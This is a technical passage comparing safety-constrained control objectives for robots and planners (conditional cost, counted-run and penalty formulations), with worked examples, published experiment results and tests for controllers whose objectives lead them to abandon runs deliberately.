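In the retry task of Roche and colleagues, a careful attempt costs 5, succeeds with probability 0.1 and does no harm if it fails. A quick attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6, but otherwise leads to a dead end. An agent that doesn't randomise chooses only how many careful attempts to make before the quick one. The *partial cost* in the table is the partial expectation, which counts failed runs as zero.

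| Careful attempts before the quick one | Successful runs | Partial cost | Conditional cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 64% | 3.74 | 5.84 |
| 2 | 67.6% | 6.75 | 9.98 |
| 5 | 76.4% | 14.92 | 19.54 |

If the requirement is 64%, the best policy makes one careful attempt and switches to a quick one if that fails. But after a failed careful attempt the agent is in the same state as before, so a policy based only on the state can't determine when to switch. If the policy also uses the running total, the agent can make the careful attempt at a total of 0 and the quick one at a total of 5.

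In the standard problem, the cost already incurred is the same for every way of continuing, so it drops out of the comparison. Under a safe-only objective, it counts only if the run succeeds. With $c$ for the cost so far and $C'$ for the cost still to come,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[C\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]\,\big|\,\text{history}\bigr]=c\cdot P(\text{success}\mid\text{history})+\mathbb{E}\bigl[C'\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]\,\big|\,\text{history}\bigr].$$

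The first term on the right depends on the probability of success, which depends on what the agent does next, so $c$ affects the choice. Roche and colleagues also prove that any policy that uses the whole history has an equivalent that uses only the state and the total. Averaging the original policy's choices over all histories that share the same state and total gives this equivalent.

### What the extra memory costs

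The controller now works with pairs of a state and an accumulated cost. If cost can be any real number, there are infinitely many pairs, as in Otsubo's 2024 model of conditional cost. Roche and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every cost is a positive whole number and that no run may exceed a budget $B$. The number of pairs is then at most the number of ordinary states times $B+1$, plus one state for success and one for failure. In their largest problem, 3,300 states become 1.5 million.

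Schmid and colleagues instead divide the cost axis into cells. Their delivery robot incurs a cost of at most 3 in each of 15 steps, or 45 in total, so the axis has 225 cells of width 0.2. With 50 by 50 cells for the position, the table has 562,500 entries. The standard problem needs at most 5,000 entries on the same floor.

Rounding also introduces an error in the recorded cost. If the midpoint represents each cell, the error is at most 0.1 per step, or 1.5 over a whole run, though the per-step errors should mostly cancel. The paper bounds the grid's effect on safety but not on cost.

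Baier and colleagues proved in 2017 that a controller maximising a conditional reward only needs to track its accumulated reward up to a *saturation point*. Beyond that point, the best policy maximises the probability of success. The saturation point can be very high. In their two-branch example, a reward of one million in one branch means the controller must count to 1,000,002 in the other. Piribauer and Baier found a saturation point for partial expectations that is quick to compute, but solving their linear program up to that point can still take exponential time.

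The counted-run objective has its own simple saturation point, $\lambda$, because a run that has cost more than $\lambda$ can no longer count. At $\lambda=20$, 125 of the robot's 225 cost cells lie beyond this point. A designer could omit those cells and switch to the safest policy once a run's cost passes $\lambda$. That policy doesn't require tracking the accumulated cost, and it also breaks the tie between safe and unsafe actions.

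### Counting or dropping a run at the end

Schmid and colleagues' algorithm turns the counted-run objective into an ordinary constrained problem, which the method for the standard problem can solve.

1. Merge all unsafe states into a single permanent failed state, so that the final state shows whether the run was safe.
2. Add a cost state $c_k$. It starts at 0 and grows by the stage cost at every step.
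3. Add a virtual step after the end of the run, with two possible actions. Action 1 counts the run, which adds its total cost to the objective and, if it was safe, adds one success to the constraint. Action 0 drops the run and adds nothing to either.
4. For a fixed $\lambda$, work backwards from the virtual step.
5. Adjust $\lambda$ by bisection and mix the policies at the two limits, as in the standard problem.

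In symbols, the backward calculation in step 4 is

$$J_N(x,c)=\min\bigl\{0,\;c+c_N(x)-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ safe}]\bigr\},$$

$$J_k(x,c)=\min_u\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[J_{k+1}\bigl(x_{k+1},\,c+c_k(x,u)\bigr)\,\big|\,x_k=x,\,u_k=u\bigr].$$

The zero in the first line represents dropping the run. The second line has no stage cost because the cost state accumulates all costs until the end. Schmid and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this enlarged problem gives an optimal policy and optimal weights for the original one. The virtual step never happens during a real run, where the controller's software only has to keep the running total.

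### Turning a ratio into a difference

Conditional cost needs one more layer because it is a ratio. Let $P$ be a policy's probability of success and $W$ its partial cost, so that its conditional cost is $W/P$. Dinkelbach's method, which dates from 1967, uses the same equivalence as the biased partial expectation:

$$\frac{W}{P}<\theta\quad\text{exactly when}\quad W-\theta P<0.$$

If $\theta$ is an estimate of the best conditional cost, the computer can look for the policy with the lowest $W-\theta P$. A negative result means that this policy beats the estimate, and its own conditional cost becomes the next estimate. A result of zero means that no policy does better. Baier and colleagues had already suggested a loop of this kind in 2017. The algorithm of Roche and colleagues puts the requirement on the success rate inside the loop:

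1. Set $\theta$ to the budget $B$, which no successful run can exceed.
2. Choose a multiplier $\mu$ for the success requirement. Give every successful run the score $C-(\theta+\mu)$ and every failed run the score 0.
3. Find the policy with the lowest expected score by working backwards from the highest accumulated cost to the lowest. This order works because every action adds at least 1 to the total, so no run can return to an earlier pair of state and cost.
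4. Adjust $\mu$ by bisection, repeating step 3 each time, and mix the two policies on either side of the required success rate.
5. Set $\theta$ to the conditional cost of the result and return to step 2. Stop when $\theta$ no longer changes.

For the retry task with a budget of 100 and a requirement of 64%, the loop runs as follows:

| Iteration | Estimate $\theta$ | Best policy that meets the requirement | $W-\theta P$ | New estimate |
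|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Five careful attempts, then quick | −61.46 | 19.54 |
| 2 | 19.54 | One careful attempt, then quick | −8.77 | 5.84 |
| 3 | 5.84 | One careful attempt, then quick | 0 | 5.84 |

In the first iteration, a success is worth 100 minus its cost, so it is worth making more careful attempts. Five attempts score −61.46, where lower is better, compared with −61.42 for four and −61.37 for six. This policy succeeds in 76.4% of runs, so the requirement is slack and $\mu$ is zero.

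At $\theta=19.54$, the policy that immediately makes the quick attempt has the lowest value of $W-\theta P$. It succeeds in only 60% of runs, so the algorithm has to raise $\mu$. One careful attempt is best when $\theta+\mu$ is between 78.5 and 83.5, which puts $\mu$ between about 59 and 64. This policy has a conditional cost of 5.84, and the third iteration confirms that no feasible policy has a lower conditional cost. If the requirement were 65%, the algorithm would mix one careful attempt, with probability 0.72, and two, with probability 0.28, for a conditional cost of 7.04.

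The backward calculation depends on $\theta$ and $\mu$ only through their sum. When the requirement binds, a single bisection on that sum would therefore find the same policy, so the outer loop is needed only when the requirement is slack.

The printed pseudocode has two errors. It updates $\theta$ only after the loop has ended, and it swaps the weights of the two mixed policies when it computes the new estimate. The text describes the method correctly.

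The two algorithms suit different tasks. Schmid and colleagues' algorithm works backwards through time, so it needs a fixed number of steps. Roche and colleagues' algorithm works backwards through cost, so a run may take any number of steps within the budget. But every step must have a positive cost, an assumption that fails if a robot can wait at no cost.

### The delivery robot in four layouts

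Schmid and colleagues tested their method on the delivery robot, which they model as a unicycle with a choice of speed $u_1$ and heading $u_2$:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+u_{1,k}\begin{bmatrix}\cos(u_{2,k}+w_{2,k})\\ \sin(u_{2,k}+w_{2,k})\end{bmatrix}+w_{1,k}.$$

$w_2$ is the steering error and $w_1$ is the random push. The controller chooses from 50 randomly drawn pairs of speed and heading. For each pair, the researchers simulated 500 moves from one point and reused them everywhere on the floor, since the disturbances don't depend on position. The backward calculation took 80 to 110 seconds on a desktop computer for each value of $\lambda$.

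One layout has a barrier with a narrow slit. The short way to the target leads through the slit, and the long way leads around the barrier. Four values of $\lambda$ gave these results over 1,000 simulated runs each:

| $\lambda$ | Successful runs | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 46% | 12.41 |
| 16 | 47% | 12.63 |
| 18 | 64% | 14.61 |
| 20 | 96% | 16.99 |

At $\lambda = 14$ the robot goes through the slit, and at $\lambda = 20$ it tends to go around. The success rate is much more sensitive to $\lambda$ in the upper half of this range than in the lower, so a designer who picks $\lambda$ by intuition could easily miss the required rate.

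Schmid and colleagues then compared the counted-run objective with the standard problem in four layouts, with $\alpha=0.6$. They computed the standard policies with their 2023 method, which uses a binary state, and found the safe-only policies with a heuristic search over $\lambda$. The table shows average costs over 1,000 runs. The success rates follow from the three averages in each row. "Learned" means a version trained by reinforcement learning.

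| Layout | Policy | All runs | Failed runs | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Standard | 9.84 | 0.96 | 16.38 | 58% |
| | Safe-only | 12.53 | 6.85 | 16.23 | 61% |
| | Safe-only, learned | 12.49 | 7.77 | 15.30 | 63% |
| Simple with slit | Standard | 9.46 | 0.68 | 16.23 | 56% |
| | Safe-only | 11.39 | 6.75 | 14.31 | 61% |
| | Safe-only, learned | 14.62 | 11.67 | 16.30 | 64% |
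| Zigzag | Standard | 8.47 | 0.72 | 13.30 | 62% |
| | Safe-only | 10.16 | 6.83 | 12.63 | 57% |
| | Safe-only, learned | 12.15 | 8.26 | 14.45 | 63% |
| Balls | Standard | 5.85 | 0.73 | 9.21 | 60% |
| | Safe-only | 5.93 | 4.10 | 7.04 | 62% |
| | Safe-only, learned | 7.93 | 5.28 | 9.31 | 66% |

With dynamic programming, the safe-only policies lowered the cost of a successful run by 1% in the simple layout, 12% with the slit, 5% in the zigzag and 24% among the balls. The grid is too coarse for the 1% difference to mean much. The zigzag result slightly overstates the improvement, because the safe-only policy succeeded less often there than the standard one. In a separate delivery scenario, the average cost of a successful run fell from 21.8 to 19.7, or about 10%.

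The average cost over all runs rose in every layout, by 1% to 27%, because failed runs cost more. Under the standard policy, a failed run costs less than 1 unit because the robot mostly stays near the start. Under the safe-only policy, the robot nearly always sets out, and it fails by hitting something on a risky shortcut, at a cost of 4 to 7 units. In the slit layout, the contribution of successful runs to the average fell from 9.2 units to 8.8, while that of failed runs rose from 0.3 to 2.6.

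The standard policy uses up its failure allowance on runs in which it never sets out, so it has to succeed almost every time it does set out. It therefore takes the long way around the barrier. Its successful runs have a cost of 16.23, almost as much as the 16.99 of the safe-only policy that succeeds in 96% of runs, but it delivers only 56% of its parcels.

The standard policy avoids the slit because using it has a higher cost per delivered parcel. If a failed run costs about 7 units, a robot that uses the slit and succeeds 46% of the time has a cost of about 20.6 units per delivered parcel, counting the failures, compared with about 17.3 for the long way around. The lowest-cost way to reach 60% is therefore to skip some runs and take the long way on the others.

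This also limits what the experiment can say in favour of the new objective. Dividing the average cost of all runs by the success rate gives the battery use per delivered parcel:

| Layout | Standard | Safe-only |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 17.1 | 20.7 |
| Simple with slit | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| Zigzag | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Balls | 9.7 | 9.5 |

If the only loss from a failed run is the battery it uses, the standard policy is better in three of the four layouts because it makes more deliveries per unit of battery. The safe-only policy is better if staying at the start defeats the robot's purpose. But under that policy, most of the robots that would have stayed at the start hit something instead, which is worse if a collision does more harm than a missed delivery. The simulation counts both as the same kind of failure.

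### Learning the policy instead

Schmid and colleagues also trained a policy for the counted-run objective with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. To cope with the scarce reward, they trained in three stages:

1. With a large $\lambda$ and random starting positions, the networks learn to reach the target from anywhere.
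2. Training continues from the robot's real starting position, still with a large $\lambda$. This usually yields a success rate above $\alpha$.
3. After every episode, the program estimates the success rate from 1,000 simulated runs. It lowers $\lambda$ if the rate is above $\alpha$ and raises it if the rate is below, until the two roughly match.

Training took from 91 minutes for the zigzag to 132 minutes for the layout with the slit. Dynamic programming would take about 13 to 18 minutes for ten values of $\lambda$.

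The learned policy was worse than dynamic programming in three of the four layouts. In the layout with the slit, it never found the shortcut. Schmid and colleagues suspect that the order of training is the cause, since a policy that starts out as safe as possible has to discover risky routes later. In these three layouts, the weaker optimiser cancelled the benefit of the better objective. Successful runs had an even higher cost under the learned policy than under the standard policy, although part of the difference may come from the learned policy's higher success rate.

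In the simple layout, the learned policy did better than dynamic programming (15.30 versus 16.23) and succeeded slightly more often. Dynamic programming finds the optimum only for its grid and its 50 actions, whereas the networks can choose any speed and heading. The dynamic programming results are therefore not the best the objective allows.

### Flat tyres and a waterfall

Roche and colleagues used 16 planning problems with at least 1,000 states each. Nine are versions of the triangular grid on which a vehicle may get a flat tyre. The shortest path crosses the interior, where there are normally no spare tyres, but a longer path along the border has them. In the other seven, an agent must cross a river to reach a goal in the bottom right corner. It moves reliably on the banks and over a bridge, but each move in the water may push it one row towards a waterfall, which is a dead end.

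The experiments compared three planners. The first, a safety-first planner, minimises the conditional cost among only the safest policies. The second minimises the average cost of all runs plus a penalty for dead ends, subject to a required success rate. It was run with penalties of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the result with the lowest conditional cost was kept. The third is the paper's own planner. The experiments used 20 evenly spaced success requirements and measured how much the second and third planners reduced the conditional cost relative to the safety-first planner.

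| Problem | Conditional cost, safety first | Reduction with a penalty (average / largest) | Reduction with the new method (average / largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres, 25 rows, 20% risk of a flat | 63.2 | 4% / 22% | 23% / 60% |
| Tyres, 25 rows, 30% risk | 72.4 | 1% / 7% | 15% / 47% |
| Tyres, 25 rows, 50% risk | 91.0 | 0% / 4% | 10% / 28% |
| River, 35 × 35, 20% risk of a push | 101.0 | 39% / 40% | 50% / 61% |
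| River, 35 × 35, 40% risk | 101.0 | 0% / 0% | 23% / 45% |

The new method had the larger average reduction in all 16 problems and solved each in under five seconds, while the planner with a penalty took up to 51 seconds. Roche and colleagues write that the gap between the two widens as flat tyres become more likely. This is true in relative terms, but the gap shrinks from 19 to 10 percentage points between the first and third rows.

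A closer test used one tyre problem with 25 rows and spares at 30% of the interior locations. With a penalty of 100, the older planner reached the goal in every run, whatever the required success rate. With a penalty of 50, it succeeded about 94% of the time even when the requirement was only 15%. Its success rate followed the requirement only with penalties of 5 and 20. The new method's success rate stayed close to the requirement throughout, and its conditional cost fell steadily as the requirement loosened.

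The largest reductions occur at required success rates that few operators would set. In this tyre problem, the largest was 40%, from 47.1 to 28.4, at a required rate of 2%. The reduction shrinks to zero as the requirement approaches the highest achievable rate, because the new objective becomes the safety-first ranking. An average over 20 evenly spaced requirements is therefore a poor guide to the benefit at 95%.

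Roche and colleagues concede that the comparison may seem unfair, since neither of the other planners minimises the conditional cost within a required success rate, but they reply that this is the point. A harder problem for interpreting the results is that their planner has a different objective from the penalty planner and can also remember its accumulated cost, which the penalty planner can't. Testing a penalty planner with the same memory would have shown how much each difference contributes. The results also don't show how much of the reduction comes from shorter routes and how much from letting high-cost runs fail, which lowers the conditional cost.

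### Strict requirements, larger systems and real machines

Schmid and colleagues compared the two objectives at $\alpha=0.6$ in all four layouts, and over a range of success rates in the layout with the slit. They simulated each policy 1,000 times, too few to reliably distinguish a success rate of 99.9% from one of 99.99%. At 99.99%, a robot has almost no allowance left for staying at home or taking shortcuts, so the policies should differ much less, but neither paper measures how much. Both papers test the controller under the same random disturbances assumed when computing its policy. Neither tests a real machine, which Schmid and colleagues leave to future work.

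The robot's state has only two dimensions. Adding two more, such as speed and heading at 50 cells each, would increase the table from 562,500 entries to 1.4 billion. If computing time grew in proportion, solving for a single value of $\lambda$ would take 56 to 76 hours. Roche and colleagues face a similar limit because their table grows in proportion to the budget. They suggest search methods that visit only the relevant part of the table.

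*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* shows one way to handle more dimensions, using a simulated quadcopter with a twelve-dimensional state. A lower-level controller brings the quadcopter to rest every 2.5 seconds, so the dynamic programme only has to plan its horizontal position. Simulating 200 short flights for each of 100 commands took about ten hours, and the backward calculation took another 72 minutes per layout. The resulting policies reached the target in 10% to 91% of 100 simulated flights, depending on the layout.

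That simulation did not use a safe-only objective. With an added preference for staying near the centre of the map, the success rate in the easiest layout fell from 91% to 86%. The score for closeness is negative and stops accumulating when the quadcopter crashes, so an early crash improves the total. A safe-only version would need the running cost as a third dimension. It would also need the probabilities of different costs over each 2.5-second interval, which the recorded flights could probably supply.

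## One mission under five objectives

The results of the published experiments depend on the objectives, the controllers' memory and the grids. A mission with a single decision isolates the effect of the objective, and a reader can check every number by hand.

A delivery robot drives a first leg that uses 5 units of battery. In half of all runs it is lucky and finishes at a total cost of 10. In the other half it finds the road closed. It can then take a long detour and finish at a total cost of 30, or stop where it is at a total cost of 5, which counts as a failure. Nothing else is random, so the controller only has to choose $f$, the share of unlucky runs that it finishes. The probability of success $V$, the expected cost of all runs $C$ and the partial cost $W$, which counts failed runs as zero, are

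$$V=0.5+0.5f,\qquad C=0.5\times10+0.5\,[30f+5(1-f)]=7.5+12.5f,\qquad W=5+15f.$$

### A required success rate of 50%

The lucky runs are enough to meet this requirement. In the standard problem, the controller minimises the expected cost, $7.5+12.5f$, so it stops every unlucky run. Half of all runs then succeed, and the expected cost is 7.5.

With a penalty $D$ for failure, stopping has a total cost of $5+D$ and finishing still has a cost of 30, so the robot finishes only if $D$ is above 25. Kolobov and colleagues' rule for giving up leads to the same threshold, because the robot has already used 5 units and the detour needs another 25. Raising the penalty from 24 to 26 therefore doubles the number of deliveries.

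Under a safety-first ranking, the robot always finishes, because that raises the success rate from 50% to 100%. The expected cost is 20.

The conditional cost is

$$\frac{W}{V}=\frac{5+15f}{0.5+0.5f},$$

which rises from 10 at $f=0$ to 20 at $f=1$. A controller that minimises it stops every unlucky run, as in the standard problem, but for a different reason. In the standard problem, stopping saves 25 units of battery. Here the saving is irrelevant, and the robot stops because a delivery at a cost of 30 would raise an average of 10.

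Under the counted-run objective, the optimiser counts the lucky runs, which already make up the required 50%, and gives the unlucky ones a weight of 0. The objective's value is $0.5\times10=5$ for any $f$. The robot may therefore finish any share of the unlucky runs, so the success rate can be anywhere from 50% to 100%. A tie-break by actual safety selects 100%.

### A required success rate of 80%

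The controller now has to finish at least 60% of the unlucky runs, since $0.5+0.5\times0.6=0.8$. In the standard problem it finishes exactly 60% of them, at an expected cost of $7.5+12.5\times0.6=15$. The two-policy mixture of Schmid and colleagues gives the same result. Before each run, the robot draws "always finish" with probability 0.6 and "stop if unlucky" with probability 0.4, so the expected cost is $0.6\times20+0.4\times7.5=15$. The multiplier is $12.5/0.5=25$, and the robot finishes every run if the penalty is above this value.

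Minimising the conditional cost leads to the same policy, with an average of $14/0.8=17.5$ per success. To calculate this average, the designer has to mix $W$ and $V$ separately, then divide. Averaging the conditional costs of the two policies in the mixture gives $0.6\times20+0.4\times10=16$, which is too low because "always finish" produces twice as many successes per run as "stop if unlucky" and so needs more weight than 0.6.

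The counted-run objective needs another 30% of runs besides the lucky ones, each with a cost of 30, so the value is $5+0.3\times30=14$. The robot can finish 60% of the unlucky runs and give each a weight of 1, or finish all of them and give each a weight of 0.6. Both score 14, so the objective still permits a success rate of 100%.

The next table shows the success rate, the average cost of all runs and the average cost of successful runs for each design. Costs exclude the penalty.

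| Objective | Success, $\alpha=0.5$ | All runs | Successful runs | Success, $\alpha=0.8$ | All runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem | 50% | 7.5 | 10 | 80% | 15 | 17.5 |
| Penalty below 25 | 50% | 7.5 | 10 | 80% | 15 | 17.5 |
| Penalty above 25 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Safety-first | 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Conditional cost | 50% | 7.5 | 10 | 80% | 15 | 17.5 |
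| Counted-run, ties left open | 50–100% | 7.5–20 | 10–20 | 80–100% | 15–20 | 17.5–20 |
| Counted-run, ties broken by actual safety | 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

If the requirement rises to 100%, every row has the same policy and a cost of 20. Roche and colleagues point out that conditional cost and ordinary expected cost are equal when the goal is always reachable and the designer requires success with certainty. At 99% the rows are already close, with an expected cost of 19.75 in the standard problem and a conditional cost of about 19.90.

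### Changing the cost of stopping

The standard problem and the conditional cost have identical rows in this table, so a designer who looked only at the resulting behaviour couldn't tell them apart. Changing what a stopped run costs separates them. Suppose the robot can no longer park at the roadside for a total of 5. It may have to drive back to the depot, for a total of 25, or keep its motors and heating on until a truck collects it, for a total of 40. With $\alpha=0.5$, the success rates are:

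| Objective | Stopped run costs 5 | Costs 25 | Costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Penalty of 10 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety-first | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conditional cost | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Counted-run, ties left open | 50–100% | 50–100% | 50–100% |
| Counted-run, ties broken by actual safety | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the standard problem, the robot finishes whenever stopping costs more than 30. A penalty of 10 lowers that threshold to 20. Under the other designs, the robot's choice doesn't depend on the cost of stopping. With conditional cost, the robot therefore still stops all the unlucky runs when a stopped run costs 40, which brings the average over all runs to $0.5\times10+0.5\times40=25$. It then delivers half as many parcels as a robot that always finishes, and uses a quarter more battery.

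Safety-first doesn't respond because every run in this mission can succeed. If some runs had to fail, the MCMP variant would include their cost. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* describes MCMP as letting a run give up only once the goal is unreachable, so an unlucky robot that could still take the detour could not choose to park.

### Choosing an objective

The choice depends on what a failure means to the operator, and on who pays for the runs that fail.

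| Situation | Objective | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The violation is reversible | Average cost of all runs, with a limit on severity | The limit |
| Failure is catastrophic and has a credible price | Average cost of all runs plus a penalty, with a chance constraint | $D$ and $\alpha$ |
| Failure is catastrophic and nobody can price it | Safety-first, or the counted-run objective with a tie-break if safety-first is too expensive | Nothing, or $\alpha$ |
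| Expensive successes still matter | Average cost, with one fixed total for every failed run | The fixed total, and $\alpha$ if there is a minimum success rate |

#### Reversible violations

If the parcel can wait and the robot can try again the next day, with a new 50% chance of an open road, stopping is the sensible choice. Each attempt costs 7.5 units on average and half succeed, so a delivery costs an average of 15 units instead of 20. Averaging over all runs, as the standard problem does, is right here because failed attempts add to the operator's total cost.

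What the designer gives up is protection for the individual parcel, since one in eight is still undelivered after three days. A limit on the delay, which is a severity constraint, fixes this. If the robot takes the detour whenever the third attempt is unlucky, every parcel arrives within three days at an average cost of

$$7.5+0.5\times7.5+0.25\times20=16.25.$$

The limit costs 1.25 units per parcel. A yes-or-no requirement of 80% for each day would cost more, at $15/0.8=18.75$ per delivery, and would still let some parcels wait indefinitely.

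#### Catastrophic failure with a price

If a failed delivery loses a parcel worth 100 units, the designer sets $D=100$ and the robot finishes every run. If the parcel is worth 15, the robot should stop when it is unlucky, and a chance constraint that forces it to continue costs the operator more than the parcel is worth.

With this choice, the designer no longer controls the success rate directly. It jumps from 50% to 100% at $D=25$ unless $\alpha$ sets a higher minimum. The designer should therefore compute this threshold before debating the exact penalty. An estimated penalty of 60 to 200 is precise enough, but a range of 15 to 40 includes the threshold and is worth narrowing. The penalty also still lets the controller reduce the cost of failed runs when two policies fail equally often.

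#### Catastrophic failure without a price

The safety-first objective needs no price on failure, and in this mission it does what most people would want, but it sets no limit on the cost it will accept for safety. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, describe a walker who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The walker can swim across at any point or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Swimming gets safer with distance from the waterfall, but only the bridge is certain to be safe, so a safety-first planner always chooses it. In their simulations of a smaller river with three strengths of current, the bridge route had a cost of 201. In the two weaker currents, planners that traded safety against cost could get a success rate very close to 100% without the bridge. An operator who would refuse to use the bridge in those two cases is putting a price on failure, or at least an upper limit on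 one.

An operator who can't name a price may still be able to name a minimum success rate. From that rate, a designer can derive a sufficient success bonus $K$ for the GUBS score. Let $R$ be the range of the score's cost utility and $V_{\max}$ the highest achievable success rate. A policy with a success rate below $\alpha$ loses more than $K(V_{\max}-\alpha)$ in expected bonus compared with the safest policy, and can gain at most $R$ through lower costs. So the optimal policy meets the requirement if

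$$K\ge\frac{R}{V_{\max}-\alpha}.$$

With $R=1$, $V_{\max}=1$ and $\alpha=0.8$, a bonus of 5 is enough, but it is far more than this mission needs. With the utility $e^{-C_{\text{run}}/100}$, finishing an unlucky run scores $0.74+K$ and stopping it scores 0.95, so the robot finishes whenever $K$ is above 0.21. The guarantee therefore makes the robot more cautious than the designer asked for. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) derives its own formula for a sufficient goal reward. On an aircraft routing problem and a block-stacking puzzle, its method had a significantly lower expected cost than a planner that puts safety first, and it avoided the failure-seeking bias of a planner that lets failed runs give up without penalty.

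The counted-run objective of Schmid and colleagues is the other option when safety-first is too expensive. With the tie-break it finishes every run here, but it does accept risks that make the counted runs cheaper. Suppose a lucky robot can also take a shortcut that finishes at a total of 7 in 90% of cases and ends in a crash in the rest. At $\alpha=0.5$, the shortcut supplies 45% of runs at a cost of 7, and the optimiser fills the remaining 5% with detours:

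$$0.45\times7+0.05\times30=4.65.$$

That is below the 5 units of the safe road, so the robot takes the shortcut and crashes in 5% of all runs. None of these crashes is deliberate, but the designer has accepted them for a small saving in battery. A designer who finds this unacceptable needs a higher $\alpha$ or a ranking that puts safety first.

#### Expensive successes that still matter

If the parcel contains medicine, a delivery is worth its cost of 30, but that cost still matters. Conditional cost neglects the value of the delivery, because the robot abandons these deliveries to improve its average. The counted-run objective neglects the cost of the detour. If roadworks raise that cost from 30 to 300, the objective's value at $\alpha=0.5$ is still 5. With the tie-break, the robot still drives the detour, at an average cost of 155 over all runs, and the objective gives it no reason to look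 for a less costly one.

A designer can cover both by replacing the cost of every failed run with the same fixed total $F$, set above the cost of the most expensive delivery that is still worth making. The controller then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[C_{\text{run}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]\bigr]+F\,(1-V)=W+F(1-V).$$

With $F=40$, finishing an unlucky run scores 30 and stopping it scores 40, so the robot finishes. It would also take a detour at 25 if there were one. Every failure scores 40 regardless of its accumulated cost, so failing at a lower cost has no advantage. Apart from a constant, this objective is Piribauer and Baier's partial expectation with a bias of $-F$. Solving it requires tracking the running total of cost, but a designer who fixes $F$ in advance can skip the two outer loops of Roche and colleagues' algorithm and use a single backward calculation.

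The fixed total does not control the cost of failed runs, so it is a poor choice if the operator has to pay for a truck to collect the robot. As under the counted-run objective, the controller also accepts more risk as a run's accumulated cost grows. Setting $F$ much higher reduces this effect, but the robot then incurs larger and larger costs for small gains in safety, as under a safety-first ranking.

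Conditional cost is still reasonable when a high-cost success is worth no more than a failure, as may be true of a firefighting drone that arrives after the fire has spread. Even then, it is usually clearer to count arrival after the deadline as a failure and choose $\alpha$ accordingly. Otherwise, the cost above which conditional cost favours failing depends on the costs of the other runs.

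## Testing whether a controller fails on purpose

A finished controller usually comes with its success rate and average cost, which don't show whether its failures come from bad luck or from the objective. Four checks can help distinguish the two causes. Splitting the costs and inspecting the actions takes only the controller and a simulator, while varying the requirement and changing the cost assigned to failures means solving the control problem again. The tester should first simulate the disturbances that the designer assumed, to rule out a wrong disturbance model as the cause of any failures.

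### Split the costs

The tester simulates the controller many times and records the average cost of all runs, $C$, of safe runs, $C_s$, and of unsafe runs, $C_u$. Solving the earlier cost split for the probability of a safe run gives

$$V=\frac{C-C_u}{C_s-C_u}.$$

For the standard policy in the "Simple" layout, Schmid and colleagues report averages of 9.84, 16.38 and 0.96, so

$$V=\frac{9.84-0.96}{16.38-0.96}=0.58.$$

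If a supplier also states a success rate, this formula shows whether the figures agree. The formula is unreliable when safe and unsafe runs have nearly equal costs, because rounding errors then dominate the result.

Unsafe runs with a cost near zero, like the 0.96 units here, are a warning sign that the controller is failing on purpose. The safe-only policy's failed runs average 6.85 units, which is more typical of collisions on the way.

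The average cost of failed runs can hide deliberate failures if the controller also fails by accident. In the go-or-stay example, 30 of the 36 failures have zero cost and the other six have a cost of 20 each, so the average is 3.3. A histogram of the failed runs' costs would show the cluster at zero. A low-cost failure may also be accidental, for example if an obstacle is right next to the start.

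For a controller that minimises conditional cost, the tester should instead look for failures concentrated in the conditions where a delivery would have cost the most. Such a controller may use more on failures than on successes. The drone that hovered on windy days used 50 units on a failed delivery and only 10 on a completed one.

### Vary the required safety

The tester solves the problem again for several values of $\alpha$ and plots the average cost of all runs and of safe runs alone. For example, the earlier robot can take its original route, which has a cost of 20 units and succeeds in 90% of runs, take the shortcut, which has a cost of 14 and succeeds in 70%, or stay at the start at zero cost.

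| Required success | All runs | Successful runs | Failed runs | Runs in which the robot stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 14 | 6 | 29% |
| 60% | 12 | 14 | 9 | 14% |
| 70% | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0% |
| 80% | 17 | 17.4 | 15.5 | 0% |
| 90% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0% |

Lowering the requirement from 90% to 70% reduces the cost of a successful delivery because the robot takes the shortcut more often. Below 70%, that cost stays at 14, while the average cost over all runs keeps falling linearly. The extra risk doesn't reduce the cost of successful deliveries, so the robot must be skipping runs. At 60%, the failed runs cost 9 units on average, which might not have looked suspicious in the first check.

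The sign of giving up is a straight line for the average of all runs combined with a flat cost for safe runs. The straight line alone isn't a warning sign, because mixing two policies always produces one, as it does here between 70% and 90%. Schmid and colleagues found the combination for the standard problem in the layout with the slit.

### Inspect the actions

If the controller is a mixed policy, the tester should simulate each of its policies separately. In the go-or-stay example, one policy succeeds in 90% of runs and the other never does, so the random draw between them determines whether the robot attempts the task.

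This works even when deliberate failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary simulation. The perfectly reliable robot with a 99.99% requirement leaves one parcel in 10,000 at the start. A test of 1,000 runs has only a 9.5% chance of including one of these failures, but a single run of the policy that stays is enough to expose the behavior.

A controller without a random draw can still give up in response to a disturbance. To detect this, the tester can compare each decision with the safest one available. Let $P^*_k(x)$ be the highest achievable probability of a safe finish from state $x$ at step $k$, or zero if the run has already failed. The solver obtains these values when it computes the safest policy. The safety lost by action $u_k$ is

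$$g_k=P^*_k(x_k)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[P^*_{k+1}(x_{k+1})\,\big|\,x_k,u_k\bigr].$$

When the tester averages these losses over all runs and adds them up, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[g_0+g_1+\dots+g_{N-1}]=V_{\max}-V.$$

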